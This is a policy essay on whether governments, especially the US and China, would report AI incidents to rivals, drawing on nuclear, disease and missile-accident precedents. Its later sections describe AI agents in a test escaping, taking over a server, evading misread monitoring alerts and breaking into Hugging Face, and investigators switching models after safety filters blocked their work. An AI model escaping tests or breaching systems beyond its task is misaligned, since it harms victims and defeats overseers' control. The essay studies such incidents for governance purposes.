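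Suppose a reactor accident has sent radioactivity across a border. The numbers here are arbitrary and have no units. If the government reports the accident, it loses 8 in exports and reputation but gains 2 from help abroad and calmer neighbours. If it hides the accident and is exposed, it loses the same 8 plus another 4 for the concealment, so L is 12. Monitoring stations will almost certainly notice the release, so p, the probability of exposure, is 0.9. The gain from reporting plus the expected loss from hiding the accident is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. This is more than the 8 lost by reporting, so the government reports.

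In a contained incident, an AI agent is out of control inside its developer's network. C is still 8 and L is still 12, but B falls to 1 because nobody abroad has noticed anything they might misunderstand. Only a leak would reveal the incident, so p is 0.1. The left side is 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2, which is less than C, so the government keeps quiet. It would have reason to report only if p rose above (8 − 1) / 12, or about 0.58. The governments in the two examples could be equally honest and have signed the same treaty.

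*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis in Africa, provides evidence on three of the four terms. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travellers could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries with the disease. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens, which raised C. The share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. From 1996 the WHO and its partners supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics, which raised B, and reporting rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change at either date.

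The same study gives evidence about p. Reporting fell much less in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are so common that nobody would have believed a government claiming to have none. But the fall after 1988 was only marginally significant after subtracting the trend in measles reporting. The WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, which may account for some of the rise.

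Data on L are scarcer, but theory suggests it depends on whether governments expect to deal with each other again. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model in which a country is more willing to report truthfully when the game repeats indefinitely than when it is played once. Presumably a government caught hiding an outbreak loses trust it will need later. Washington and Beijing will certainly deal with each other again, though each may already expect the worst of the other.

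### How AI changes the terms

AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents and outbreaks in at least five ways that matter to reporting. Four of them change a term in the formula, and the table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. The starting case is a spillover incident that outsiders have a good chance of tracing, with B = 2, p = 0.7, L = 12 and C = 8.

| Situation | Change | B + p × L | C | Does the government report? |
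|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 10.4 | 8 | Yes |
| The recipient is a rival | C rises to 11 | 10.4 | 11 | No |
| The rival might also mistake the incident for an attack | C rises to 11, B to 4 | 12.4 | 11 | Yes |
| Outsiders are poor at detecting incidents | p falls to 0.3 | 5.6 | 8 | No |
| Nobody has agreed what counts as an emergency | L falls to 8 | 7.6 | 8 | No |
| The project has military uses | C rises to 15 | 10.4 | 15 | No |

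C is higher when the report goes to a rival, because the report may reveal how a model works or where its safeguards fail. L stays the same, because an outsider who merely notices the incident learns much less. Suspicion raises C further. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But a rival is also the recipient most likely to read an accident as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. For an incident like that, B could be larger than any other term.

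Ambiguity lowers L. If nobody agreed beforehand that an incident had to be reported, a government caught hiding it can say that it broke no promise. The table assumes that this defence works completely, so the government loses the 8 it would have lost by disclosing, but not the extra 4 for concealment. Even domestic laws leave room for this defence. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed. Commitments between Washington and Beijing are even less specific. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details.

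When an incident involves military use, better detection may not be enough to make a government report it. With C at 15, even certain exposure would bring the left side only to 14, so the government would rather let its rival discover the incident than explain it. It might still send a bare notice, which has a lower C than a full account because it reveals less. In January 2020, China similarly sent a first notice well before the fuller details.

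The fifth difference is that a private company usually holds the facts, which makes it a second reporter with its own B, p, L and C. The company may fear lawsuits or lost customers more than any foreign reaction. If it tells its government about six incidents in ten, and the government passes on half of those, the rival hears of three in ten. A company can also disclose an incident publicly, which raises p to 1 for a government that had hoped to keep it secret.

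These differences change the sizes of the terms but not the formula. The third premise therefore requires only that governments weigh the same considerations for an AI incident as for a reactor accident, even if the AI incident is less visible or more damaging to report.

### Why governments delay more often than they deny

A government can report an event later, but it cannot take back a report, so waiting is attractive while the facts are uncertain and the event might still turn out to be harmless.

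Meanwhile, p changes over the course of an outbreak. If B is 2, L is 12 and C is 8, reporting becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.5. On the first day, officials may think there is a 20 percent chance that anyone abroad will find out, which makes the left side 4.4. By the fourth day patients have begun to travel, p has risen to 0.4 and the left side is 6.8. On the seventh day p reaches 0.6, the left side is 9.2 and the government reports. Outsiders later record a delay of six days, though the officials were no more honest on the seventh day than on the first.

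Denial lasts only if p stays low. Once outsiders have detected an event, p becomes the chance that they can also prove who caused it. Moscow soon admitted the Chernobyl accident, which its neighbours could keep measuring, but nobody has admitted causing the 2017 ruthenium release.

Delay can also turn into denial, because after a week of silence the government has to admit the silence as well as the outbreak. If that raises C from 8 to 10, the left side, at 9.2, is now too small, and the government waits until p passes two-thirds. If L also grows by 2, because exposure becomes more embarrassing too, the left side rises to 10.4 and the government still reports on the seventh day.

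For AI, this suggests that a late report is likely after a spillover incident, because outsiders can examine their own damaged systems and p should rise with time. After a contained incident, p stays near its starting value unless somebody leaks, and the government may never have a reason to report it.

### Events that nobody found

All seven cases in the record fit the model, but this is weaker support than it seems because the record cannot include accidents that governments successfully hid.

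Suppose 100 dangerous events happen, 50 of them visible and 50 hard to see. Outsiders have a 90 percent chance of discovering a visible event that a government hides, and a 10 percent chance of discovering a hard-to-see one. Governments report 40 of the visible events and 10 of the hard-to-see ones, so the true reporting rate is 50 percent. Of the events that governments hide, outsiders discover 9 of the 10 visible ones and 4 of the 40 hard-to-see ones. A historian can then know about 63 events, 50 of them reported, and will calculate a reporting rate of 79 percent because the other 37 were never reported or discovered.

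The historian will also conclude that concealment always fails, because governments hid 50 events and the historian knows of only the 13 that outsiders found. If most of the governments that were found out then confess, the record will regularly show silence, then exposure, then admission. Part of the link between detection and reporting therefore comes from how events enter the record.

Comparing visible events with hard-to-see ones would mislead the historian in the other direction. In the record, governments report 82 percent of visible events and 71 percent of hard-to-see ones, but the true figures are 80 and 20 percent. The record is therefore a poor test of the first premise, which could be truer than the record suggests.

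If most AI incidents are hard to see, the error grows. Suppose 20 of the 100 events are visible and 80 are hard to see, and governments behave as before. They now report 32 events, and outsiders discover 10 of the rest. The true reporting rate falls from 50 to 32 percent, but the rate a historian calculates from known cases falls only from 79 to 76 percent. Someone judging the US–China incident channel by its known cases could decide that it works almost as well as the older systems.

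Concealment has often come to light through luck. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examined five security agreements and drew lessons for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, failed to detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, and the outside world learned of it from defectors. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Governments plan to hide weapons programmes from the start, so these cases are weak evidence of how often states conceal accidents. They do show that a clean record can depend on whether one insider decides to talk. AI incident records have a similar gap. The main databases rely on news articles (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025), so they omit any incident that no journalist hears about.

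Researchers can reduce this bias by following every country over time, including the ones that report nothing. The meningitis study did so, though its data were still counts of reports, not outbreaks. Concealment explains the fall in reports after 1988 better than vaccination does, because the fall was concentrated in countries with few cases. If vaccination had caused it by preventing epidemics, countries with large epidemics should have reported less often too. Unmeasured changes in the countries with few cases could also have contributed.

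### Few cases, and fewer between rivals

Only two of the seven governments (29 percent), Japan's and South Africa's, warned others before anyone abroad had noticed. Famous cases are never a random sample, but even if these were, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4 to 71 percent. The record supports a claim about what makes reporting more likely, but not a numerical estimate of how often AI emergencies would be reported.

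The past record offers even less evidence about reporting between rivals. The US–China channel is meant for private warnings between competing governments, and no government gave a competitor such a warning in any of the seven cases. The Soviet Union made a public announcement, and most of the later reports went to the WHO or the IAEA.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technologies required close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rivals have helped each other with safety, but this risk rose with the technical detail involved. Hatz also relays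 other scholars' warnings that nuclear history happened only once, that its records may be biased and that nobody can observe what would have happened under other policies.

### Whether AI is too different

The debate over nuclear comparisons began with regulation rather than accident reporting. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that AI might need an agency like the IAEA, and several specialists objected. Stewart (2023) wrote that the nuclear model was a poor way to regulate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, pointed out that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, whereas AI is essentially software. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Two years later AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation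 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) added that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no scarce input comparable to uranium, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

Much of this is aimed at controlling who may have the technology, and a reporting duty does not depend on that. Nobody controls the ingredients of influenza, and states still report outbreaks of it. AI Frontiers itself recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization as a better model, and Gomez and colleagues note that that organization's rules require no-blame investigations of near-misses. The point about gradual strategic value does matter, because it means even a modest technical detail in an incident report could help a competitor, which raises C.

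The objection about traces is harder to answer because it directly affects p. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker argues that states could verify AI agreements about as well as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips. That may be right for a limit on computing power. But an inspector who counts chips would not notice an agent misbehaving on them, so better hardware checks would do little to expose incidents.

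Other writers borrow from emergency practice. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, suggested that something like the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre could maintain crisis channels for AI. He also described how little such agencies can do against a major power or a state under its protection, as when Russia blocked stronger action over Syria's chemical weapons. In the model, a powerful state has a small L. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that AI companies notify a government agency quickly, as American nuclear plants must do within 1 to 24 hours depending on severity. That precedent is useful for domestic law but is weak evidence about rivals, because a plant operator answers to a regulator that can punish it, and neither Washington nor Beijing answers to the other.

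Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which approaches failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Prediction requires a closer match than these uses do, because a prediction fails if AI differs in something that drives governments' decisions. The motives in the model are general enough to apply to AI despite most of the differences that critics list. The size of p may be different for AI, and if it is, a forecast of frequent reporting based on nuclear experience would be the first to fail.

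Speed is another difference. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but spreads much faster, so treaty-like methods may be too slow. The model predicts late reports for many visible incidents, and lateness matters more when the danger is software. An agent breaking into computers could reach systems in many countries within the roughly three days that the health rules allow for a notification. A warning on the third day would help the owners clean up but would come too late to protect their systems.

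## Warning a rival instead of an international agency

Governments report reactor accidents to the IAEA and outbreaks to the WHO, neither of which competes with them, but a government using the US–China incident channel would be telling its main competitor. That makes disclosure more harmful to the government that reports, but a report can also keep the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. Which effect is larger depends on what the report contains and how much the rival already knows.

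### What an agency can offer the reporter

The WHO questions a government before alerting others, and it passes on much of what it learns in confidence. The IAEA runs an online system for urgent nuclear notices. According to Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, the system had more than 1,000 registered users from over 150 countries, who could also use it to ask for information or help. Wallin and Reddie describe the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, which relays the news to officials around the world, as an independent arbiter. A neighbour that distrusts the reporting government may still believe the centre.

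A rival can check a report only with its own intelligence services, and it has no duty to keep the contents secret unless the two sides have agreed on one. It also can't offer much help. Vaccines gave African governments a reason to report meningitis, but American and Chinese developers would not let each other's engineers examine a misbehaving model. A rival can help only by acting on its own territory, for instance by disconnecting computers that a runaway agent has taken over. Nobody else can do this for the reporting state, but it helps only if the agent has reached the rival's systems.

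### What a report gives away

Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test, finds an unknown flaw in a Chinese port's login software within an hour, and breaks into the port's network. A full account would show Chinese officials how good the model is at hacking. It would also reveal how the agent got out of the test, and so how well the developer protects its systems, which would be useful to a spy who wants to steal the model.

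The report might also describe which instructions made the model ignore its safeguards. Wallin and Reddie note that AI systems are similar enough for an attack on one to work on others. Chinese developers could therefore use the report to fix their own models, and Chinese hackers could use it to attack American ones.

Finally, reporting an emergency gives the rival an argument for demanding that the sender slow down. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes Chinese suspicion that American calls to slow AI development could be used to hold back Chinese companies. The suspicion has some basis. On 20 November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips,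 including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. If a Chinese official reported a runaway model, Washington could use the report to justify more restrictions.

Wallin and Reddie are more optimistic about sharing safety information. They argue that research on making AI safe is largely separate from research on making it perform better, so rivals can share their safety research while guarding their performance research. Companies already do this when they publish safety studies but keep their training methods secret. The distinction works well for test methods but less well for incidents, because describing what an agent did also reveals what it can do.

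A country gives away more by reporting a contained incident to a rival than by reporting one that reached the rival's systems. The port's own engineers can study the agent's tracks, so they would learn little about its hacking skill from an American message that they couldn't work out themselves. If the agent had never left the developer's network, everything in the report would be new to Beijing.

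### Telling a rival that it was an accident

To the port's staff, the escaped agent looks like a skilled intruder working from American addresses. Chinese officials could take it for the start of an attack and respond in kind. The American government would then benefit greatly from saying quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in. According to Tom's Hardware, the two sides discussed before the September summit telling each other when an autonomous system had done something the other might mistake for an attack.

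Disavowals of this kind are likely to be the most common reports between rivals, because they protect the sender. A government would have reason to send one even if it did not care about the port. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

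A warning can be more convincing if it comes before the victim notices the intrusion. Suppose officials in Beijing initially see a 30 percent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They think half of all governments responsible for an accident would warn the victim that early, but only 5 percent of attackers would, since a warning spoils the attack. An early warning then cuts their estimate to about 4 percent. If the port discovers the intruder before any warning comes, the estimate rises to about 45 percent. A later denial barely changes it, because nearly every attacker would deny the attack too.

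The content of the message can also help the rival tell an accident from an attack. An attacker is unlikely to hand over a list of the computers it has broken into, whereas a government with a runaway agent wants the victim to shut those computers off. Such a list also reveals little about the model. But a government can warn early only if it knows about the escape, and a developer may take days to notice it, so silence is weaker evidence of an attack than the calculation assumes.

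### India's missile in Pakistan

India and Pakistan offer a close test of this argument because they are rivals with nuclear weapons and several crisis lines. On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43 local time. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50, after flying 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and injured nobody, but it damaged property.

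| Date | Who spoke | What they said | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March, evening | Pakistan's military | An object from India had crashed in Pakistan | Press conference |
| 10 March, night | Pakistan's foreign ministry | Protest at the violation of its airspace | Summons to India's chargé d'affaires |
| 11 March | India's defence ministry | A malfunction had caused an accidental launch | Public statement |
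| 12 March | Pakistan's government | Why had India not told it at once? | Public statement |

India issued a statement calling the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022) after Pakistan had gone public and protested in person (Udayavani, *India says missile that landed in Pakistan fired accidentally, orders high-level probe*). The Federation of American Scientists notes that India could have alerted Pakistan on high-level military hotlines straight after the launch, and that Pakistani officials said it did not.

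Some Indians dispute this. Unnamed sources in ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired ‘during inspection’ at secret IAF base, Pakistan ‘didn’t track’* said India had informed Pakistan long before the press conference but refused to say when or at what level. In The Wire's *India needs to come clean on accidental firing of missile*, a retired Indian officer believed the army's hotline had carried a warning, but the outlet could not confirm this. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a research institute in Islamabad, replied that no official Indian statement mentions earlier notice. The institute is not neutral, but its point is strong, because a government that had called promptly would have had good reason to say so once Pakistan publicly accused it of silence.

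With no word from India, Pakistan reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. Defence sources said the alert lasted until 14 March, three days after India's explanation. Pakistan's Press Information Department, in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), dismissed India's late account as a "simplistic explanation" and demanded a joint investigation.

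India and Pakistan had several relevant agreements, but none clearly obliged India to call:

- Under a 2007 agreement, each must immediately notify the other of an accident relating to nuclear weapons that could create a risk of fallout or nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *India, Pak sign `transperancy treaty`* (2007). This missile was unarmed. The agreement's last announced extension also covered only 2017 to 2022, and it is unclear whether the governments had renewed it by 9 March.
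- A 2005 agreement requires notice of missile tests. As Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, each side must give at least 72 hours' warning, but the agreement applies to ballistic missiles and leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.
- A 1991 agreement on military aircraft, whose text is in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, requires each side to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and tell the other air force the results. It comes closest, but it sets no deadline for a first warning.

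India also changed its explanation, first blaming a technical malfunction and later human error. Dawn's *India sacks 3 for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March* reported that the government dismissed three officers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had signed a contract worth about $375 million in January to sell the missile to the Philippines, so admitting a faulty missile would have been more damaging than admitting a careless crew. AI companies would also rather blame the person who set up a test than the model they sell.

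The case supports the prediction that a state will disavow an accident on a rival's territory, but not that it will do so quickly or through the crisis line. Delhi may have thought an unarmed missile was unlikely to start a war in peacetime, and so seen little benefit in calling immediately. If the missile had landed during the two countries' 2019 fighting, India would have had more reason to call, but Pakistan would have had less reason to believe India's explanation.

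### The 1971 agreement and the American–Chinese crisis lines

The United States and the Soviet Union had tried to close gaps like these half a century earlier. Their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. Both were to send urgent messages over the direct link between their capitals.

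The duty therefore covered governments that saw something they could not explain, as well as governments that had caused an accident. An AI version would let Chinese officials who find an unexplained AI agent in a port's computer systems ask whether Washington knows anything about it, without first accusing anyone. Such a question may often come before any American warning, because port staff could notice the agent before its developer does.

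The Soviet Union warned the United States directly in October 1986, the day after a Soviet missile submarine caught fire in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. It said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It had been much slower to speak about Chernobyl that April. But a crippled submarine near the American coast was hard to hide, and the United States could easily have misinterpreted it, so Moscow had unusually strong reasons to speak.

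The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1971 agreement, and their crisis lines have a poor record. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without an answer, and the presidential line installed in 1998 was not used. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter the two sides had negotiated.

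In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace. The Pentagon made this public on 2 February, and the next day China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that wind had blown off course. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused and later said that the American use of force had not created a suitable atmosphere for a call. When the two countries' defence chiefs spoke in April 2024, Improve the News' *US China defense chiefs hold first talks in months* reported that it was their first direct conversation in almost 18 months.

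In 2023 China, like India before it, called its balloon's flight over the United States an accident only after the other side had announced it. Washington rejected the explanation and maintained that the balloon was built for spying. The Pentagon later assessed that it had collected no intelligence while crossing the country, and American officials thought winds might have pushed it off its intended route. The explanation that Washington rejected may therefore have been partly true.

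Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines with China had rung for hours in empty rooms when Americans tried them. The equipment worked, but in 2001 and 2023 Chinese officials thought that the United States had wronged them, and they had reasons not to talk while their own leaders decided what to do. Officials who have just found an American AI agent in a Chinese port might react the same way, even if the caller wants to tell them how to stop it. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), so both presumably see room for improvement.

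### What specialists expect of the AI channel

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He added that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve talks.

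McGuire and Chan describe different effects of the same lead. A government that feels safely ahead may worry less about a modest disclosure, whereas one trying to catch up has more to learn from its rival's reports. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thought that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The risk of exposing such information also makes a full report unattractive.

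Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could lead to further progress. Her division is sensible, but a channel can use it only if the recipient can tell an accident from an attack, which the 2023 balloon incident suggests is hard.

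Others put more weight on regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) had described in *Ahead of Beijing* how they took the case for collaboration on loss of control to China themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the administration was right to put AI on the agenda in Beijing, but accepted that sceptics of official dialogue on AI, including former American officials, had good reason for their doubts.

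Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University saw a conversation about risks as the most realistic near-term goal. Such a conversation would not oblige anyone to report an incident, but officials who have already discussed risks with each other may find an emergency call easier to interpret.

### Remedies for the cost of telling a rival

One proposal is for rivals to use their hotline routinely. Operators of the Washington–Moscow link have long exchanged test messages every hour, which confirms that the equipment works and someone is on duty. It also makes receiving a message unremarkable. Routine exchange can outlast good relations. Russia promised in 2023 to keep sending notices of missile launches even as the New START arms treaty broke down. But a hotline in regular use may still go unused when it is needed. The Indian and Pakistani military operations chiefs speak every week, and CISS, a Pakistani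 research centre, calls their hotline one of the few working confidence-building measures between the two countries. By Pakistan's account, India still did not use it in March 2022. Test messages can show whether a hotline is staffed, but they don't give a government a reason to use it.

Wording agreed in advance would address a different obstacle. In 2001 the two governments spent days negotiating a letter in which the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. Washington could say that it had not apologised for causing the collision, and Beijing could tell its public that it had. Nobody should have to draft such sentences while an agent is moving through a port's computers. India and Pakistan already attach a standard form to their agreement on missile tests, reproduced in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification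 Of Flight Testing*. A form for AI incidents could state that sending it admits no fault, and then ask for a few facts:

- when the incident began and which addresses the activity came from
- whether the agent is still active
- what the sender is doing to stop it
- which official the recipient can call

These facts help the victim and reveal little about how the model works. Such a form would make the first message politically easier to send. It would not end the dispute, because India's 2022 statement also expressed regret without accepting blame, and Pakistan immediately asked for more.

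Limits on how the recipient may use a report are harder to make credible. India and Pakistan must treat their missile test notices as confidential, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Agreement on Pre-notification of the ‘Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles’*. A similar rule for AI would protect the sender against embarrassment, because the sender would see a leak and could respond by ending the exchange. The sender could also partly check a promise not to cite reports as grounds for export controls, since governments usually give public reasons for such measures. But it could never verify that the rival's intelligence service had ignored a description of a weak safeguard, so it would protect technical secrets better by leaving them out of the report.

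A third party could receive the report instead, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. It could check the sender's account, keep the technical details confidential and pass on only the warning. After the BrahMos launch, an investigator that both sides trusted might have made India's explanation more convincing than an inquiry by India's own armed forces did. This arrangement suits an accident that both sides already know about better than a first warning, because an intermediary adds delay and the sender wants the rival to know at once that nobody intended an attack.

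An intermediary also would not hide who sent a report if only two governments reported to it, because each would know that an anonymous report came from the other. An agency can make a safety lesson anonymous by removing the country's name when dozens of countries might have supplied it. Anonymity would therefore require more members, including other countries with advanced AI developers. Wallin and Reddie favour an institution with universal membership, though for other reasons, including that it would not divide countries into haves and have-nots.

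## How visible AI incidents are to outsiders

Outsiders noticed the ruthenium cloud of 2017 within days but took almost two years to trace it. Noticing an event, attributing it to someone and proving the attribution are separate steps, but the reporting formula combines them into one number, p, the chance that outsiders find out.

That shortcut does little harm when applied to reactor accidents but a good deal when applied to AI incidents. In 2026 some victims noticed a break-in but did not know that an AI developer was behind it. Others noticed nothing until the developer contacted them.

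### Why a plume nearly settles its own case

Radioactive material contains evidence about its source. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a laboratory that finds it knows that atoms were splitting within the past few weeks. Caesium-134 forms inside a working reactor but hardly at all in a nuclear explosion, which lets scientists tell a reactor accident from a weapons test. Weather models can then identify a likely place of release, as they did in 2017. The air filter that caught the material can also be kept, so a laboratory in another country can measure it again without trusting the first.

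An AI agent that breaks into a computer leaves behind IP addresses, account names, passwords and commands. But an address may belong to a cloud company that rents the machine to somebody else, and the account may be stolen. Even a victim who could identify the model would not know who was running it, because anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose files are public, on their own computers, and developers sell access to other models all over the world.

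Splitting p into its parts, again with arbitrary numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose neighbours have a 95 percent chance of noticing a plume, a 90 percent chance of tracing it once they notice, and an 80 percent chance of proving the source once they trace it. They then have a 68 percent chance of proving the source, and a further 17 percent chance of suspecting the right government without being able to prove it. If that government loses 12 when the source is proved and 6 when it is only suspected, its expected loss from silence is about 9.2. Adding a benefit of 2 from reporting gives 11.2, more than the 8 it would lose by disclosing, so it reports.

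Suppose the victim of an AI agent has an 80 percent chance of noticing, and a 50 percent chance at each later step. There is then a 20 percent chance of proof and a 20 percent chance of mere suspicion, so the expected loss is 3.6 and the total is 5.6. The government keeps quiet, although the victim was nearly as likely to notice the agent as the neighbours were to notice the plume.

### Detectors for radiation, disease and AI

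European governments run several thousand automatic probes that measure radiation around the clock, and they share the readings. The probes would detect another Chernobyl, but the ruthenium was too faint for them. The Ring of Five laboratories detected it because they draw large volumes of air through filters and examine what sticks. Both kinds of station are in the countries that want the information, so they need no permission from the country that had the accident.

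Disease surveillance depends much more on people. ProMED, which began in 1994, takes emailed reports from doctors, vets and anyone else who has heard something. Specialist moderators check and comment on the reports before sending them to subscribers. The rumour it carried about SARS in February 2003 came from an online chat room for teachers. Every patient who seeks treatment is a possible source, and any competent laboratory can identify the pathogen from a sample.

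Finding out where an outbreak began is harder, as the Dutch discovery of earlier Omicron samples showed. But the health rules require the country where the patients are to report the disease, whatever its source. The WHO can therefore question a government as soon as it hears of sick people in that country. With AI, the damage may be in one country and the responsible developer in another, so outsiders who notice the damage can't tell from it which government should have given the warning.

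Outsiders can learn of an AI incident from several sources. The victim has its own security logs. Software registries, where programmers download shared code, scan new uploads for malware. Cloud and network companies record who rented which machine, though they would normally release a customer's name to their own country's police, not to a foreign ministry. Intelligence services may intercept a developer's messages, and outside evaluators sometimes get access to its records. Employees also talk to reporters, and in 2026 this mattered more than most technical methods.

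### Incidents that stay inside the developer's systems

OpenAI had a serious but contained incident about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in a cybersecurity test took over an internal server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but staff linked the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders recognised the takeover and disconnected the server. Testing resumed on 7 July.

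The only outsider known to have heard anything then was JFrog, which makes the server's software and received a report of the flaw on 6 July. Such reports are routine for software companies. The public learned of the takeover on 5 August, 40 days after it began, when OpenAI described it at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the talk. OpenAI volunteered the information, but by then it was explaining a break-in that was already public. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had much less reason to mention the server.

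A government also depends on the developer to understand its own warning signs. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents communicating with one another, although an internal team had seen some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Even an honest government could have passed on only what OpenAI's staff understood at the time.

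### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other

The main break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company published a notice on Thursday 16 July. It had detected the intruder earlier that week through its own automated analysis of security data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model had powered the agents.

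The victim had therefore noticed the incident and recognised it as the work of AI, but could not attribute it. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work because the material looked like an attack. They finished with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), an earlier OpenAI talk gave the date as 16 July.) On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging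 Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the attack to an AI agent without naming the agent's owner.

OpenAI went public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the attribution came from comparing the two companies' evidence. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying.

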